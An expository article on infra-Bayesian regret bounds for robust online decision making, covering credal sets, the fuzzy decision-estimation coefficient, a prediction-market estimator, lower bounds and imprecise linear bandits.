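# Infra-Bayesian regret bounds for robust online decision making

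## Models that predict sets of distributions, and regret against the worst case

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds are theorems about how fast an agent can learn to act well when each of its hypotheses only partly describes the world. They are part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed as groundwork for AI alignment. A classical hypothesis assigns a single probability distribution to what the agent will observe after an action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a set of distributions, and the agent judges the action by the worst one.

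Kosoy proved the first of these bounds in a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, dated May 2024. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) dealt with a family of problems that have a linear structure, and a journal version of the same title (Kosoy, 2025) came out in July 2025. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) introduced the general theory in April 2025, with upper and lower bounds for a much wider range of problems. It appeared that summer at COLT, the main conference on the mathematics of machine learning.

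### Bandits, regret and realizability

Learning theorists usually start from the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. On each round, an agent picks one of several arms and receives a reward. In the classical version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent doesn't know, so the agent has to try the arms to learn which are good. Regret is the total reward the best arm would have given in expectation, minus the total the agent receives. With K arms and T rounds, the best algorithms keep worst-case regret to the order of √(KT), and no algorithm can achieve a lower order. Worst-case regret per round therefore falls towards zero as T grows, dropping to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many rounds.

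In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also change the state of its environment. Theorists often divide the process into episodes, runs of a fixed number of steps after which the environment resets. Appel and Kosoy treat this as a bandit problem by counting each episode as one round. The "arm" is the agent's policy for the episode, meaning its rule for choosing actions in every state, and the observation is everything that happens during the episode.

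Classical guarantees of this sort assume realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class (the list of candidate descriptions the agent starts with) contains a correct description of the environment. This assumption may be reasonable in a board game, but it is not for an agent in the physical world. An exact Markovian description of the world, in which the present state fixes the odds of the next, would need an astronomically large state space, and the world's computational complexity far exceeds that of any agent inside it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add that the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated.

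Even in a small environment, a learner's assumptions can fail when other agents are also learning. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice uses one that doesn't, Bob's assumption is false.

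Low regret on every hypothesis in the class also doesn't guarantee low regret outside it. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one always worse than the other, and a hypothesis class that contains only bandits. The agent plays the worse action as long as its observations strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. No bandit with any real randomness alternates perfectly for long, so the agent's regret is tiny on every hypothesis in the class. But in an environment that always alternates, the agent plays the worse action forever.

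### Describing part of the world

Much of the world is still predictable, and an agent that made no predictions would waste what it can know. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that learns to clean, cook and move things. Fixed probability distributions describe the robot's own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but not the people in the house, whose conduct may depend on how the robot treated them last week. Similarly, physics and common driving habits explain part of the traffic around a self-driving car, but individual drivers have their quirks, and the objects that come into sensor range vary by day and district in ways nobody can model.

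Such a mixture can be formalized as a credal set, which is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. (Appel and Kosoy call it an "imprecise belief".) Kosoy introduces it with a classic puzzle about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red less for the second urn than for the first, and likewise for black. A credal set can represent this pattern, but a single distribution cannot, because under any one distribution the values of the red and black bets on an urn add up to $100. Suppose an agent assumes only that the chance of red is between 40 and 60 per cent. In the worst case, either bet has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so each is worth $40. This is the worst-case expectation, the smallest expected value under any distribution in the set. Adding mixtures and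 limits of distributions to make a set convex and closed does not change that smallest value.

A model M is a function that assigns each action *a* a credal set M(*a*) over observations. The agent knows the reward, between 0 and 1, for each action and observation. Under M, the guaranteed reward of an action, f^M(*a*), is its worst-case expected reward over M(*a*). The model's maximin value is the largest guaranteed reward of any action, max_a f^M(*a*).

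The environment, written θ, takes the history so far and the agent's current action and returns one distribution over observations. If that distribution lies in M(*a*) for every history and every action, the environment is consistent with M, and M is a true model. "Nature", the field's name for whatever generates the observations, may pick a different distribution each round, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done, but the distribution must lie in M(*a*), which never changes. Kosoy treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard or impossible to model, so the robot's owners need not be working against it.

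This framework requires only a much weaker form of realizability. The class must still contain a true model, but a true model can leave nearly everything about the environment unspecified, and several models can be true of the same environment.

Credal sets are the simple case of the wider theory, and the regret bounds need nothing more general. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory sequence of posts, begins with credal sets and moves on to more general objects. The software agent that Aryal and colleagues built uses one of these, a scaled distribution paired with a constant. The constant accounts for reward on branches of history that observation has ruled out.

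### The regret formula

For a learning algorithm π, a model M and a horizon of T rounds, Appel and Kosoy define regret as

REG(π, M, T) = max over all θ consistent with M of [ T · max_a f^M(*a*) − E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ].

The first term in the brackets is T times the maximin value, which is the total reward an agent that knew M could guarantee. The second is the total reward π collects against θ, averaged over the randomness of both. Their difference is the shortfall in one environment, and the maximum in front takes the largest shortfall over all environments that M permits.

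Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and a class of two models. Under M1, arm A has a mean reward of at least 0.6 and arm B could give any reward. Under M2, arm B has a mean reward of at least 0.7 and arm A could give any reward. The maximin values are 0.6 for M1 and 0.7 for M2. If the actual mean rewards are exactly 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, both models are true. Over T = 1,000 rounds, an agent that pulls each arm 500 times has an expected total reward of 650. M1 guarantees 600, so the shortfall against M1 is −50, which means the agent does better than the guarantee. M2 guarantees 700, so the shortfall against M2 is +50.

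These two figures are for a single environment, but REG takes the worst case over all the environments a model permits. M1 also permits an environment in which B pays nothing. There the half-and-half agent collects 300, so its regret against M1 is 300. An agent that always pulls B would do perfectly in the original environment, but its regret against M1 is 600. To have low regret on both models, an agent must find out which arm is reliable. If it succeeds, its average reward in any environment approaches or exceeds the highest maximin value among the true models, which is 0.7 here. It can do this without working out which models are true.

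### How other settings handle an unpredictable world

The classical stochastic bandit is the special case in which every credal set contains a single distribution. Worst-case expectation then becomes ordinary expectation, so the formula reduces to ordinary regret.

Adversarial bandits do not assume fixed reward distributions. On each round, nature assigns a reward to every arm by any rule before the agent chooses, and regret compares the agent's total reward with that of the best fixed arm in hindsight. This is a more demanding standard than a maximin value. If arm B gave a reward of 0.9 on each of 1,000 rounds, arm A gave 0.6, and the agent collected 700 in total, the agent would have a hindsight regret of 200 but no regret against M2's maximin value.

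In the two-arm class, the arm with the highest guaranteed reward under a true model has at least that expected reward on every round, whatever rule nature follows. An algorithm with low regret against the best fixed arm therefore also has low regret against every true model's guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak note that this reduction works whenever the number of arms is finite, so the two-arm class is learnable with a standard adversarial algorithm.

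The reduction doesn't help when there are infinitely many arms, or so many that a bound growing with their number is too loose to be useful. Adversarial theory then needs the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. Kosoy gives the example of a city that resets the timing of its traffic lights every day. In a toy version, one road leads from a residential district to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each model fixes the expected traffic on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips, but leaves the split between beach and cinema open. Drivers might abruptly change their habits when one light grows a second longer, so the reward can change abruptly as the timings vary. The credal sets remain regular, which is enough for Kosoy's bound. Some structure is still necessary. Kosoy reports, without spelling out the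 argument, that simple bandits whose hypotheses are only inequalities on expected reward often have poor bounds.

Robust reinforcement learning is closer in spirit. It uses robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action leads to a set of possible distributions over what comes next. According to Appel and Kosoy, most of that literature takes each set to be a ball around a central distribution and lets the algorithm train on the central distributions. For example, a robot might practise in a simulator and then work in a world that differs from it by a bounded amount. This requires building a simulator that accurate first, and realizability must hold for the simulator. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the real environment while nature is already making its choices, and its sets need not be balls.

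### Why not compete with hindsight?

When episodes are long, there may be no algorithm that keeps hindsight regret low within a practical number of episodes. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied games that run for H steps per episode against an opponent whose moves the learner cannot see. They proved that for any H of at least 2 and any number of episodes K, there is a game in which every algorithm has worst-case hindsight regret of order at least min{√(2^H · K), K}. The game needs at most two states and two learner actions per step. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to K until K reaches the order of 2^H, which is about a billion episodes when H is 30.

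The proof constructs an environment that works like a combination lock. A fixed string X of H bits determines the correct moves, and a second string Y, which the opponent redraws each episode, scrambles the states that the learner passes through. Since Y is uniformly random, the states carry no information about X. The learner can learn about X only from the reward at the end, which requires every bit to be right, so it effectively faces a bandit with 2^H arms. Its regret is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, which opens the lock in every episode.

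A maximin benchmark removes the difficulty because an opponent with that much control could also change X every episode. The learner could then open the lock only by luck, so the game's guaranteed value is small. Tian and colleagues used the game's minimax value as their benchmark and proved a sublinear regret bound against it. Appel and Kosoy cite the impossibility theorem as the reason for their own choice. Extra information makes low hindsight regret achievable only in some cases. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret of order √K is possible when either the comparison class or the opponent's policy class is small, and exponentially hard to achieve when neither is.

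Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is even lower than the minimax value that Tian and colleagues use. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark lets nature respond to the learner's current action, whereas the players in Tian and colleagues' work move simultaneously. The difference can be large in a game like matching pennies, where a player who tosses a coin wins half the time against a simultaneous opponent but never against one who sees the coin first. Liu and colleagues also define a stronger standard, which limits the hypothetical opponent to the policies that the real one played. When the opponent never changes its policy, that standard is the same as hindsight regret.

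### The price of a vague model

Kosoy calls the weaker notion of regret "the price we have to pay", and how much weaker the guarantee is depends on the class. If the two-arm class contained only M1, an agent could earn 0.6 a round forever with zero regret, even while arm B gave 0.9. In the extreme case, a model that allows every distribution for every action is true of every environment. Its maximin value is the lowest possible reward, so every algorithm has zero regret against it, including one that picks its actions blindly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which surveys infra-Bayesian guarantees for general environments, describes them as "pretty weak" so far but presents the theory as a possible step towards better ones.

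The regret bound applies to each true model separately, so it does not automatically reflect what several imprecise models imply together. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, two of which give a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. One model predicts the first outcome with probability at least 0.4, another predicts the second with probability at least 0.4, and both are correct. Together they imply an expected reward of at least 0.8, but each alone guarantees only 0.4. For the bound to use the 0.8 guarantee, the designer has to add the combined model to the class, which gives the agent a larger class to learn.

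## The general upper bound: the decision-estimation coefficient and the prediction-market estimator

Appel and Kosoy prove their upper bound with a two-part algorithm. An estimator predicts the outcome of every action from past rounds, and a decision rule uses those predictions to choose the next action. The regret depends on the estimator's accuracy and on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient (fuzzy DEC), a property of the hypothesis class. The fuzzy DEC measures how much reward an agent must risk losing against models that it can barely distinguish from its current estimate using its data. The design adapts a classical theory in which every model assigns a single outcome distribution to each action.

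### The classical coefficient

An agent that always takes the action that looks best under its current estimate can go wrong forever, because the results of that action may never show that another is better. It has to try other actions too, and each trial may cost reward. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) to measure this trade-off. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, gave a version with a hard cutoff. For an estimate M̂ and a scale ε, it is

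min over p, max over M of E_{*a*∼p}[ max_b f^M(*b*) − f^M(*a*) ], subject to E_{*a*∼p}[ D²(M(*a*), M̂(*a*)) ] ≤ ε².

Here p is the distribution from which the agent draws its action, and D is the Hellinger distance. For two distributions μ and ν over a finite set of observations, D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ_o √(μ(*o*)ν(*o*)), which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcome. (Both classical papers use twice this quantity, which changes only constants.) The formula describes a game in which the agent picks p and an opponent then picks the model under which p loses the most reward. The opponent can pick only models whose predictions are close to the estimate on the actions that p makes likely. If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose p so that its next observation will help to confirm or rule out any model under which it would lose a lot.

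In a bandit with K arms, suppose the estimate gives every arm a mean reward of 0.5, while each of K rival models makes a different arm better by Δ. Only pulling that arm can reveal the difference, and the squared distance between the rival and the estimate at that arm is of order Δ². If an agent spreads its pulls evenly, its average squared distance from each rival is of order Δ²/K. Rivals within the cutoff of ε² can therefore have Δ up to order ε√K, and the coefficient is of the same order. Foster, Golowich and Han's regret bound is roughly T times the coefficient at ε = √(ln|H|/T), where |H| is the number of models. For this bandit, the bound is √(KT·ln|H|), close to the optimal √(KT).

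The distance compares whole distributions because mean rewards can leave out useful information. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, the best arm gives rewards whose low-order binary digits encode the arm's number, so one pull identifies it even though its mean is only moderately higher than the others'.

The 2021 paper's algorithm, Estimations-to-Decisions, computes an estimate each round and draws an action from the p that attains the minimum. The central theme of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) is that the decision-estimation coefficient both limits what any algorithm can achieve and determines how much Estimations-to-Decisions explores.

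### Adapting the coefficient to credal sets

When a model assigns each action a credal set, the distance has to compare an estimate with a set. Appel and Kosoy use a one-way distance,

D(Ψ→Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

which is the furthest that any member of Ψ lies from its nearest neighbour in Φ. If the estimate is a single distribution, this is just its distance to the nearest member of the model's set. An estimate that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 is at distance zero from a model that puts the probability at 0.8 or more. It is also at distance zero from a model that allows any probability at all. The direction matters, since the squared distance from that second model's set to the estimate is about 0.68, the figure for a coin that always lands tails. A two-way distance would therefore count a vague model as far from every precise estimate, even though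 no data could contradict it.

Appel and Kosoy also change the measure of loss, subtracting the estimate's expected reward, f^M̂(*a*), instead of f^M(*a*). The two-arm class from the previous section shows why. M1 guarantees a mean reward of 0.6 on arm A and nothing on B, and M2 guarantees 0.7 on B and nothing on A. Suppose the estimate gives A a mean of 0.6 and B a mean of 0.7, so that both models are at distance zero. The classical formula would give a pull of B a loss of 0.6 against M1, because M1 guarantees nothing there. Any mix of the two arms would have a loss of at least 0.32 against one of the models, and more data would not reduce it. With the new formula, a pull of B has a loss of −0.1 against M1 and 0 against M2.

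The cutoff is also soft. The opponent picks a sub-probability distribution over models (weights that add up to at most 1), and the weighted sum of the models' squared distances can be at most ε². If the opponent picks a single model at squared distance 2ε², its weight can be at most one half, so at most half of its loss counts. At 10ε², at most a tenth counts. A hard cutoff at ε² would exclude both models.

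Altogether, the fuzzy DEC of a class H around an estimate M̂ is

dec_ε(H, M̂) = min over p, max over μ of E_{M∼μ, *a*∼p}[ max_b f^M(*b*) − f^M̂(*a*) ], subject to E_{M∼μ, *a*∼p}[ D²(M̂(*a*)→M(*a*)) ] ≤ ε²,

where p ranges over distributions on actions and μ over sub-probability distributions on H. The fuzzy DEC of the class, dec_ε(H), is the largest value over all estimates. It is never negative, because the opponent can give every model a weight of zero.

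The soft cutoff also has a mathematical advantage. The 2021 version of the classical DEC has no cutoff and instead subtracts γ times the squared distance from the loss, for some constant γ. Foster, Golowich and Han showed that this penalized version bounds their hard-cutoff version from above, but that the two are not equivalent in general. For the fuzzy DEC, Appel and Kosoy prove that when H is compact, dec_ε(H, M̂) equals the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of γε² plus the penalized coefficient, with negative values of the coefficient counted as zero. A bound on either form therefore gives a bound on the other, and the proof for linear bandits relies on this.

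### The algorithm, round by round

Appel and Kosoy keep the name Estimations-to-Decisions. Their version takes the number of rounds T, a small failure probability δ, an estimator, and a bound β on the estimator's inaccuracy, which is how far its estimates stray in total from a true model. It starts with the full class, H₁ = H, and on each round t does the following.

1. The estimator takes the history and returns M̂_t, which predicts a distribution over observations for every action.
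2. The algorithm finds the distribution p_t that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC around M̂_t, with the surviving models H_t in place of H and with ε² = β/T.
3. It draws an action from p_t and records the observation.
4. For each model, it adds the average squared distance from M̂_t under p_t to a running total. It drops every model whose total exceeds β.

With high probability, the last step never drops a true model. The regret bound would hold even without this step, because the proof only requires that the true model be among those considered. Dropping other models can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

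### Accuracy and optimism

The theorem asks two things of the estimator. The inaccuracy bound β(T, δ) is a number such that, for every true model M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t E_{*a*∼p_t}[ D²(M̂_t(*a*)→M(*a*)) ] ≤ β.

The optimism bound α(T, δ) limits how much the estimates overstate reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t E_{*a*∼p_t}[ f^M̂_t(*a*) − f^θ_t(*a*) ] ≤ α,

where f^θ_t(*a*) is the expected reward under the distribution that nature actually uses on round t. Both bounds must hold whatever nature does within the true model, and however the agent chooses its actions.

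In classical theory, an accurate estimate can't overstate the reward by much, because an estimate close to the one true distribution must also have nearly the right mean reward. This doesn't hold for credal sets. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true model that guarantees a mean reward of at least 0.7 on some arm. The arm actually pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The estimate lies inside the model's set on every round, so the inaccuracy is zero, even though the estimator overstates the reward by 0.1. Suppose there is also another arm that pays 0.85, and a second true model that guarantees exactly this. An agent that trusts the estimate of 0.9 will keep choosing the first arm and lose 0.05 a round against the second model, and nothing it observes will count as an error under either model.

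### The regret bound

Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that for every model M in the class,

REG(π, M, T) ≤ 2T·dec_ε(H) + α(T, δ) + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β(T, δ)/T),

where π is the Estimations-to-Decisions algorithm and REG is the regret defined earlier.

The proof takes the worst environment that M permits and splits the expected shortfall of each round into two parts:

max_b f^M(*b*) − f^θ_t(*a*) = [ max_b f^M(*b*) − f^M̂_t(*a*) ] + [ f^M̂_t(*a*) − f^θ_t(*a*) ].

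The second part is the estimate's optimism, which totals at most α over all rounds. The inaccuracy and optimism bounds each fail with probability at most δ, and a failure adds at most 1 to the regret per round, so failures add at most 2Tδ to the expected regret over T rounds.

For the first part, let x_t be the average squared distance from the estimate to M under p_t. If x_t is at most ε², the opponent in the fuzzy DEC could have given M a weight of 1. Since the algorithm chose p_t to minimize the opponent's best result, the first part is at most dec_ε(H). If x_t is larger, the opponent could have given M a weight of ε²/x_t. Then ε²/x_t times the first part is at most dec_ε(H), so the first part is at most (x_t/ε²)·dec_ε(H). In both cases the first part is at most (1 + x_t/ε²)·dec_ε(H).

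Over T rounds, the 1s sum to T. The other terms sum to at most β/ε², because the x_t sum to at most β, and β/ε² equals T by the choice of ε. The total is therefore at most 2T, which gives the factor of 2. The soft cutoff is essential to the argument because it limits the loss even on rounds when the estimate is far from the true model. Foster, Golowich and Han's hard cutoff doesn't directly limit the loss on those rounds, and they needed a considerably more complicated algorithm and analysis to get their upper bound.

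### An estimator built as a betting market

The theorem is useful only with an estimator whose α and β grow slowly. Appel and Kosoy construct one called the Robust Universal Estimator, which works like a prediction market. Each model in the class has a bettor. There is also a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts, and a uniform bettor, who treats all observations as equally likely. A bettor's wealth is its weight in the next estimate.

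For each action, the market distribution μ is the one that minimizes a sum weighted by wealth. Each model's bettor contributes twice the squared distance from μ to the model's credal set, and the pessimist contributes a small constant η times the expected reward under μ. (The uniform bettor counts as a model that predicts the uniform distribution.) After an observation *o*, the estimator multiplies the wealth of model M's bettor by

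√(ν(*o*)/μ(*o*)) + D²(μ→M(*a*)),

where ν is the member of M(*a*) nearest to μ.

Suppose the market's probability of heads is 0.5, and a model's set contains every distribution with a probability of heads of 0.8 or more. The distribution in the set nearest to the market's has heads at 0.8, and the squared distance between them is about 0.051. If the coin lands heads, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by √(0.8/0.5) + 0.051, or about 1.316. On tails the factor is √(0.2/0.5) + 0.051, or about 0.684. The two factors average 1 under the market's probabilities, so the bet is fair at the market's odds. The bettor gains about 19 per cent on average if the real probability of heads is 0.8, and about 32 per cent if the coin always lands heads, so it profits on average whichever distribution nature picks from the model's set. If a model's set contains the market distribution, its bettor has a factor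 of 1 for every outcome, which amounts to not betting.

The choice of μ keeps the total wealth constant whatever the outcome. At the minimum of the weighted sum, a small shift of probability towards any one observation does not change the sum to first order. This means that the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' factors is exactly 1 for each possible observation. The uniform bettor ensures that the market never gives an observation zero probability, which would cause a division by zero. Its share of the wealth can be arbitrarily small.

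The market has to become accurate because total wealth is conserved, so no bettor can ever own more than the total. In the coin example with heads at 0.8, the bettor's wealth would grow by about 15 per cent a round if the market stayed at 0.5. Starting with 1/200 of the total, the bettor would own everything after about 37 rounds, so the market has to move before then.

The pessimist limits optimism in the same way. Its factor is 1 + η(*m* − *r*), where *m* is the reward the market predicted and *r* is the reward received. With T = 10,000, Appel and Kosoy's choice of η is about 0.0083. If the market kept predicting 0.9 for a win-or-lose arm whose true average reward was 0.8, the pessimist would double its wealth in about 840 rounds. It starts with nearly half the total wealth, so the error cannot last longer than that on average. The pessimist also affects the market distribution directly.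 The model that guarantees 0.7 is equally compatible with all estimates between 0.7 and 1, so unless another bettor's term counteracts it, the pessimist's term lowers the estimate to about 0.7.

Theorem 2 makes this precise. The pessimist starts with nearly half of the wealth, and the bettors for the |H| models share the other half equally. The estimator then satisfies

β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ) and α ≤ √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2·ln(1/δ))).

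The first bound holds because a true model's bettor can multiply its wealth by at most 2|H|, and the logarithm of its wealth grows by at least the accumulated squared distance minus ln(1/δ), which allows for bad luck. This bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating in the classical case. The second bound holds because the pessimist can at most double its wealth, again with an allowance for chance.

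### The size of the bound

For a class of 100 models, with T = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, β is ln(20,000), about 9.9, and ε is about 0.031. This example assumes that the fuzzy DEC of the class equals ε.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 2T·dec_ε(H) | 629 |
| α | 470 |
| 2Tδ | 200 |
| Total regret bound | about 1,300 |

This is 0.13 a round, which is a loose guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, with δ lowered to 0.001, the bound falls to about 0.014 a round. Increasing the number of models from 100 to 10,000 raises the total bound over 10,000 rounds by only about a tenth, provided that the fuzzy DEC still equals ε. However, a larger class can have a larger fuzzy DEC, and in some classes the fuzzy DEC shrinks much more slowly than ε.

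### Infinite classes

Many natural classes are infinite, for example when a model has a parameter that can take any value in an interval. The standard remedy is to approximate the class with a finite list of models. The covering number N(H, *r*) is the smallest number of models from H such that every model in H is within distance *r* of one on the list, for every action. This two-way distance is the larger of the two one-way distances between the models.

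Running the market on the list itself would not be safe. If the true model is not on the list, its nearest neighbour may be slightly wrong, and nature may use distributions just outside the neighbour's sets. Appel and Kosoy therefore fatten each model on the list, adding to its credal sets every distribution within distance *r*. The fattened neighbour contains all of the true model's distributions, so it is itself a true model, and Theorem 2 applies. A classical model has no room for this move because it must predict a single distribution. The resulting estimator has the same optimism bound as before, and for any *r* its inaccuracy bound is at most

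2·ln(2N(H, *r*)/δ) + 8T*r*².

A smaller *r* reduces the second term but needs a longer list. If the class has a finite dimension *d*, meaning that ln N(H, *r*) grows like *d*·ln(1/*r*), then an *r* of about 1/√T gives a β of order *d*·ln T + ln(1/δ). (In the preprint, Appel and Kosoy define this dimension with N in place of ln N, which seems to be a misprint because their next step needs the logarithm.) With *d* = 10 and the earlier values of T and δ, β is about 110 if N(H, *r*) is exactly (1/*r*)^*d*, and ε rises from 0.031 to about 0.105.

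### What the results assume

Besides a true model in the class and a known reward function, the algorithm requires the value of T in advance. A designer can remove this requirement by doubling the horizon and restarting the algorithm each time the horizon runs out. The Robust Universal Estimator requires a finite set of observations, but Theorem 1 does not depend on this estimator. The theorem also holds when another measure of error replaces the squared Hellinger distance, provided the fuzzy DEC and the inaccuracy bound both use the new measure.

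Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency. Their theorem bounds how many rounds of experience the agent needs, but none of the results bounds the computation required. The estimator is computable when the class and the set of observations are finite, but it has to keep a separate account for every model. The decision rule must solve a minimax problem over all distributions on actions in each round. In reinforcement learning, an "action" is a whole policy, so even a small environment can have an enormous number of actions.

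## The rates proved: when learning is possible, linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes

To get a learning rate for a class H from the upper bound 2T·dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, one must first work out the class's fuzzy DEC, dec_ε(H). Appel and Kosoy did this for linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes. They also proved a lower bound, which shows that a class cannot be learned at a useful rate if its fuzzy DEC shrinks too slowly.

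### When learning is possible

Appel and Kosoy use "learnable" to mean power-law learnable: some algorithm has worst-case regret that grows no faster than T^*q*, for some *q* below 1, on every model in the class. An algorithm with regret of order T^(3/4) halves its regret per round when it gets 16 times as many rounds. Regret of order T/ln T would not qualify, even though regret per round still falls to zero, and halving the regret per round would take roughly the square of the original number of rounds.

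Corollary 1 gives a sufficient condition. Suppose the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as ε^*p* for some positive *p*. Suppose also that, with δ = T^(−*q*), the estimator's inaccuracy bound grows no faster than T^*s* and its optimism bound no faster than T^*r*, with *s* and *r* below 1. Substituting ε = √(β/T) into the upper bound then gives regret of order T to the power

max(1 − *p*(1 − *s*)/2, *r*, 1 − *q*),

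which is below 1.

The conditions on the estimator are fairly mild. When the set of observations is finite, the prediction market meets the optimism condition for any class. If the log covering number ln N(H, *r*) grows like *r*^(−*k*) as *r* shrinks, the best choice of *r* makes the inaccuracy bound of order T^(*k*/(*k*+2)). This is still sublinear, so even an infinite-dimensional class can be learnable, though more slowly. For example, with *k* = 2 and a fuzzy DEC of order ε, the regret is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

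The proof of the lower bound, Proposition 3, starts with the estimate M̂ at which the fuzzy DEC is largest and treats it as an environment. Any algorithm that runs in it for T rounds produces some average distribution p̄ over actions. By the definition of the fuzzy DEC, there is a model M that is close to M̂ under p̄ and against which p̄ loses a lot. Nature can mimic M̂ by answering each action *a* with the member of M(*a*) nearest to M̂(*a*). This environment is consistent with M, but the algorithm receives almost the same data as before, so it behaves almost the same way and suffers the loss.

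The difficulty is that small differences accumulate. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole histories can be of order T·ln T times the average squared distance per round. At ε = 1/√T, where the upper bound roughly evaluates the fuzzy DEC, the algorithm could tell the two environments apart. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a smaller scale. If dec_ε(H)/ε^*p* tends to infinity for some *p* between 0 and 1, then every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order

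T·dec_ε′(H), where ε′ = (T·ln T)^(−1/(2(1−*p*))).

The condition on *p* ensures that the loss outweighs the error from imperfect mimicry, which is of order (ε′)^*p*. For *p* = 1/2 and T = 10,000, ε′ is about 0.00001, whereas 1/√T is 0.01. This difference in scale leaves a gap between the two bounds, which Appel and Kosoy illustrate with three cases, ignoring estimation error and logarithms:

| Fuzzy DEC | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
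|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For a fuzzy DEC of order ε^*q*, the upper bound has exponent 1 − *q*/2 and the lower bound has exponent 1 − *q*/(2(1 − *q*)). The lower exponent reaches zero at *q* = 2/3, so the lower bound is uninformative for easier classes, which have larger *q*. Foster, Golowich and Han's lower bound for classical models is much tighter. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds from other variants of the DEC, in a framework that also covers robust decision making.

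Proposition 3 is loose, but it is enough to prove Corollary 2: if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, then no algorithm achieves regret of order T^*q* for any *q* below 1. Together, the corollaries determine whether a class is power-law learnable, provided that it has a good enough estimator and its fuzzy DEC doesn't alternate between fast and slow decay at different scales. This test matters only for infinite classes, because in a finite class an agent can consider only the actions that are best for at least one model and run a standard adversarial bandit algorithm on them.

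### Credal sets defined by linear equations

Kosoy's linear bandits are an infinite class with enough structure to be learned. In her traffic-light example, a city times the lights at two junctions, where one road crosses the road to the beach and the road to the cinema. The outcome is the number of trips on each of the three roads, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights. If a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 60, a driver meets a red light with probability 0.4 and then waits 20 seconds on average, so the average wait across all drivers is 8 seconds.

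A model specifies two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, through two equations:

E[crossing trips] = θ₁ and E[beach trips + cinema trips] = θ₂.

The credal set contains every distribution over outcomes that satisfies both. In the worst case, all the leisure traffic goes through the junction where it waits longer. A city that knew θ₁ and θ₂ could therefore get the best guarantee by using the same timings at both junctions.

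Kosoy makes four assumptions about the general class:

1. A credal set depends only on the mean outcome. It contains every distribution whose mean lies in some closed convex set.
2. Linear equations, without further inequalities, pick out that set of means from the set of possible outcomes.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and it changes by no more than the outcome does.
4. The equations have the form F(*a*, *z*, *y*) = 0, where *a* is the arm, *y* is the mean outcome and *z* is a vector that describes the model. F is linear in *z* and in *y*. Some possible outcome satisfies the equations for every arm and model, and no equation is redundant.

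The vector *z* has Z dimensions, and there are W equations. In the traffic example W is 2 and Z can be 3, with one coordinate for each unknown average and one for a constant.

The restriction to means is less limiting than it looks, because a designer can include the square and higher powers of the reward in the outcome. The restriction to equations is more serious, and Kosoy says she made it only to simplify the proof. It excludes the first section's two-arm class, whose models are inequalities such as "at least 0.6". If the outcome is a single reward number, a credal set must either fix the mean reward or allow every distribution. However, there can be infinitely many arms.

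### Optimism with imprecise models

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), keeps a set of models that the data have not ruled out. In each cycle it finds the model in the set with the highest maximin value, plays that model's best arm repeatedly, and averages the outcomes. Every distribution that nature picks must satisfy the true model's equations, so the average outcome must nearly satisfy them too. Once the average is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, the algorithm drops the models whose equations don't fit the average and starts a new cycle.

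If the average outcome fits the optimistic model, the agent has lost little. Since the reward is convex in the outcome, the average reward is at least the reward of the average outcome, which nearly meets the model's guarantee. That guarantee is at least as high as the true model's, provided the true model is still in the set. If the average doesn't fit, the agent narrows the surviving set by a factor of at least 2(Z + 1) in some direction, which cuts the set's volume by a constant factor. After on the order of Z² cycles, up to logarithmic factors, the set is too thin in the relevant directions for further regret to matter much.

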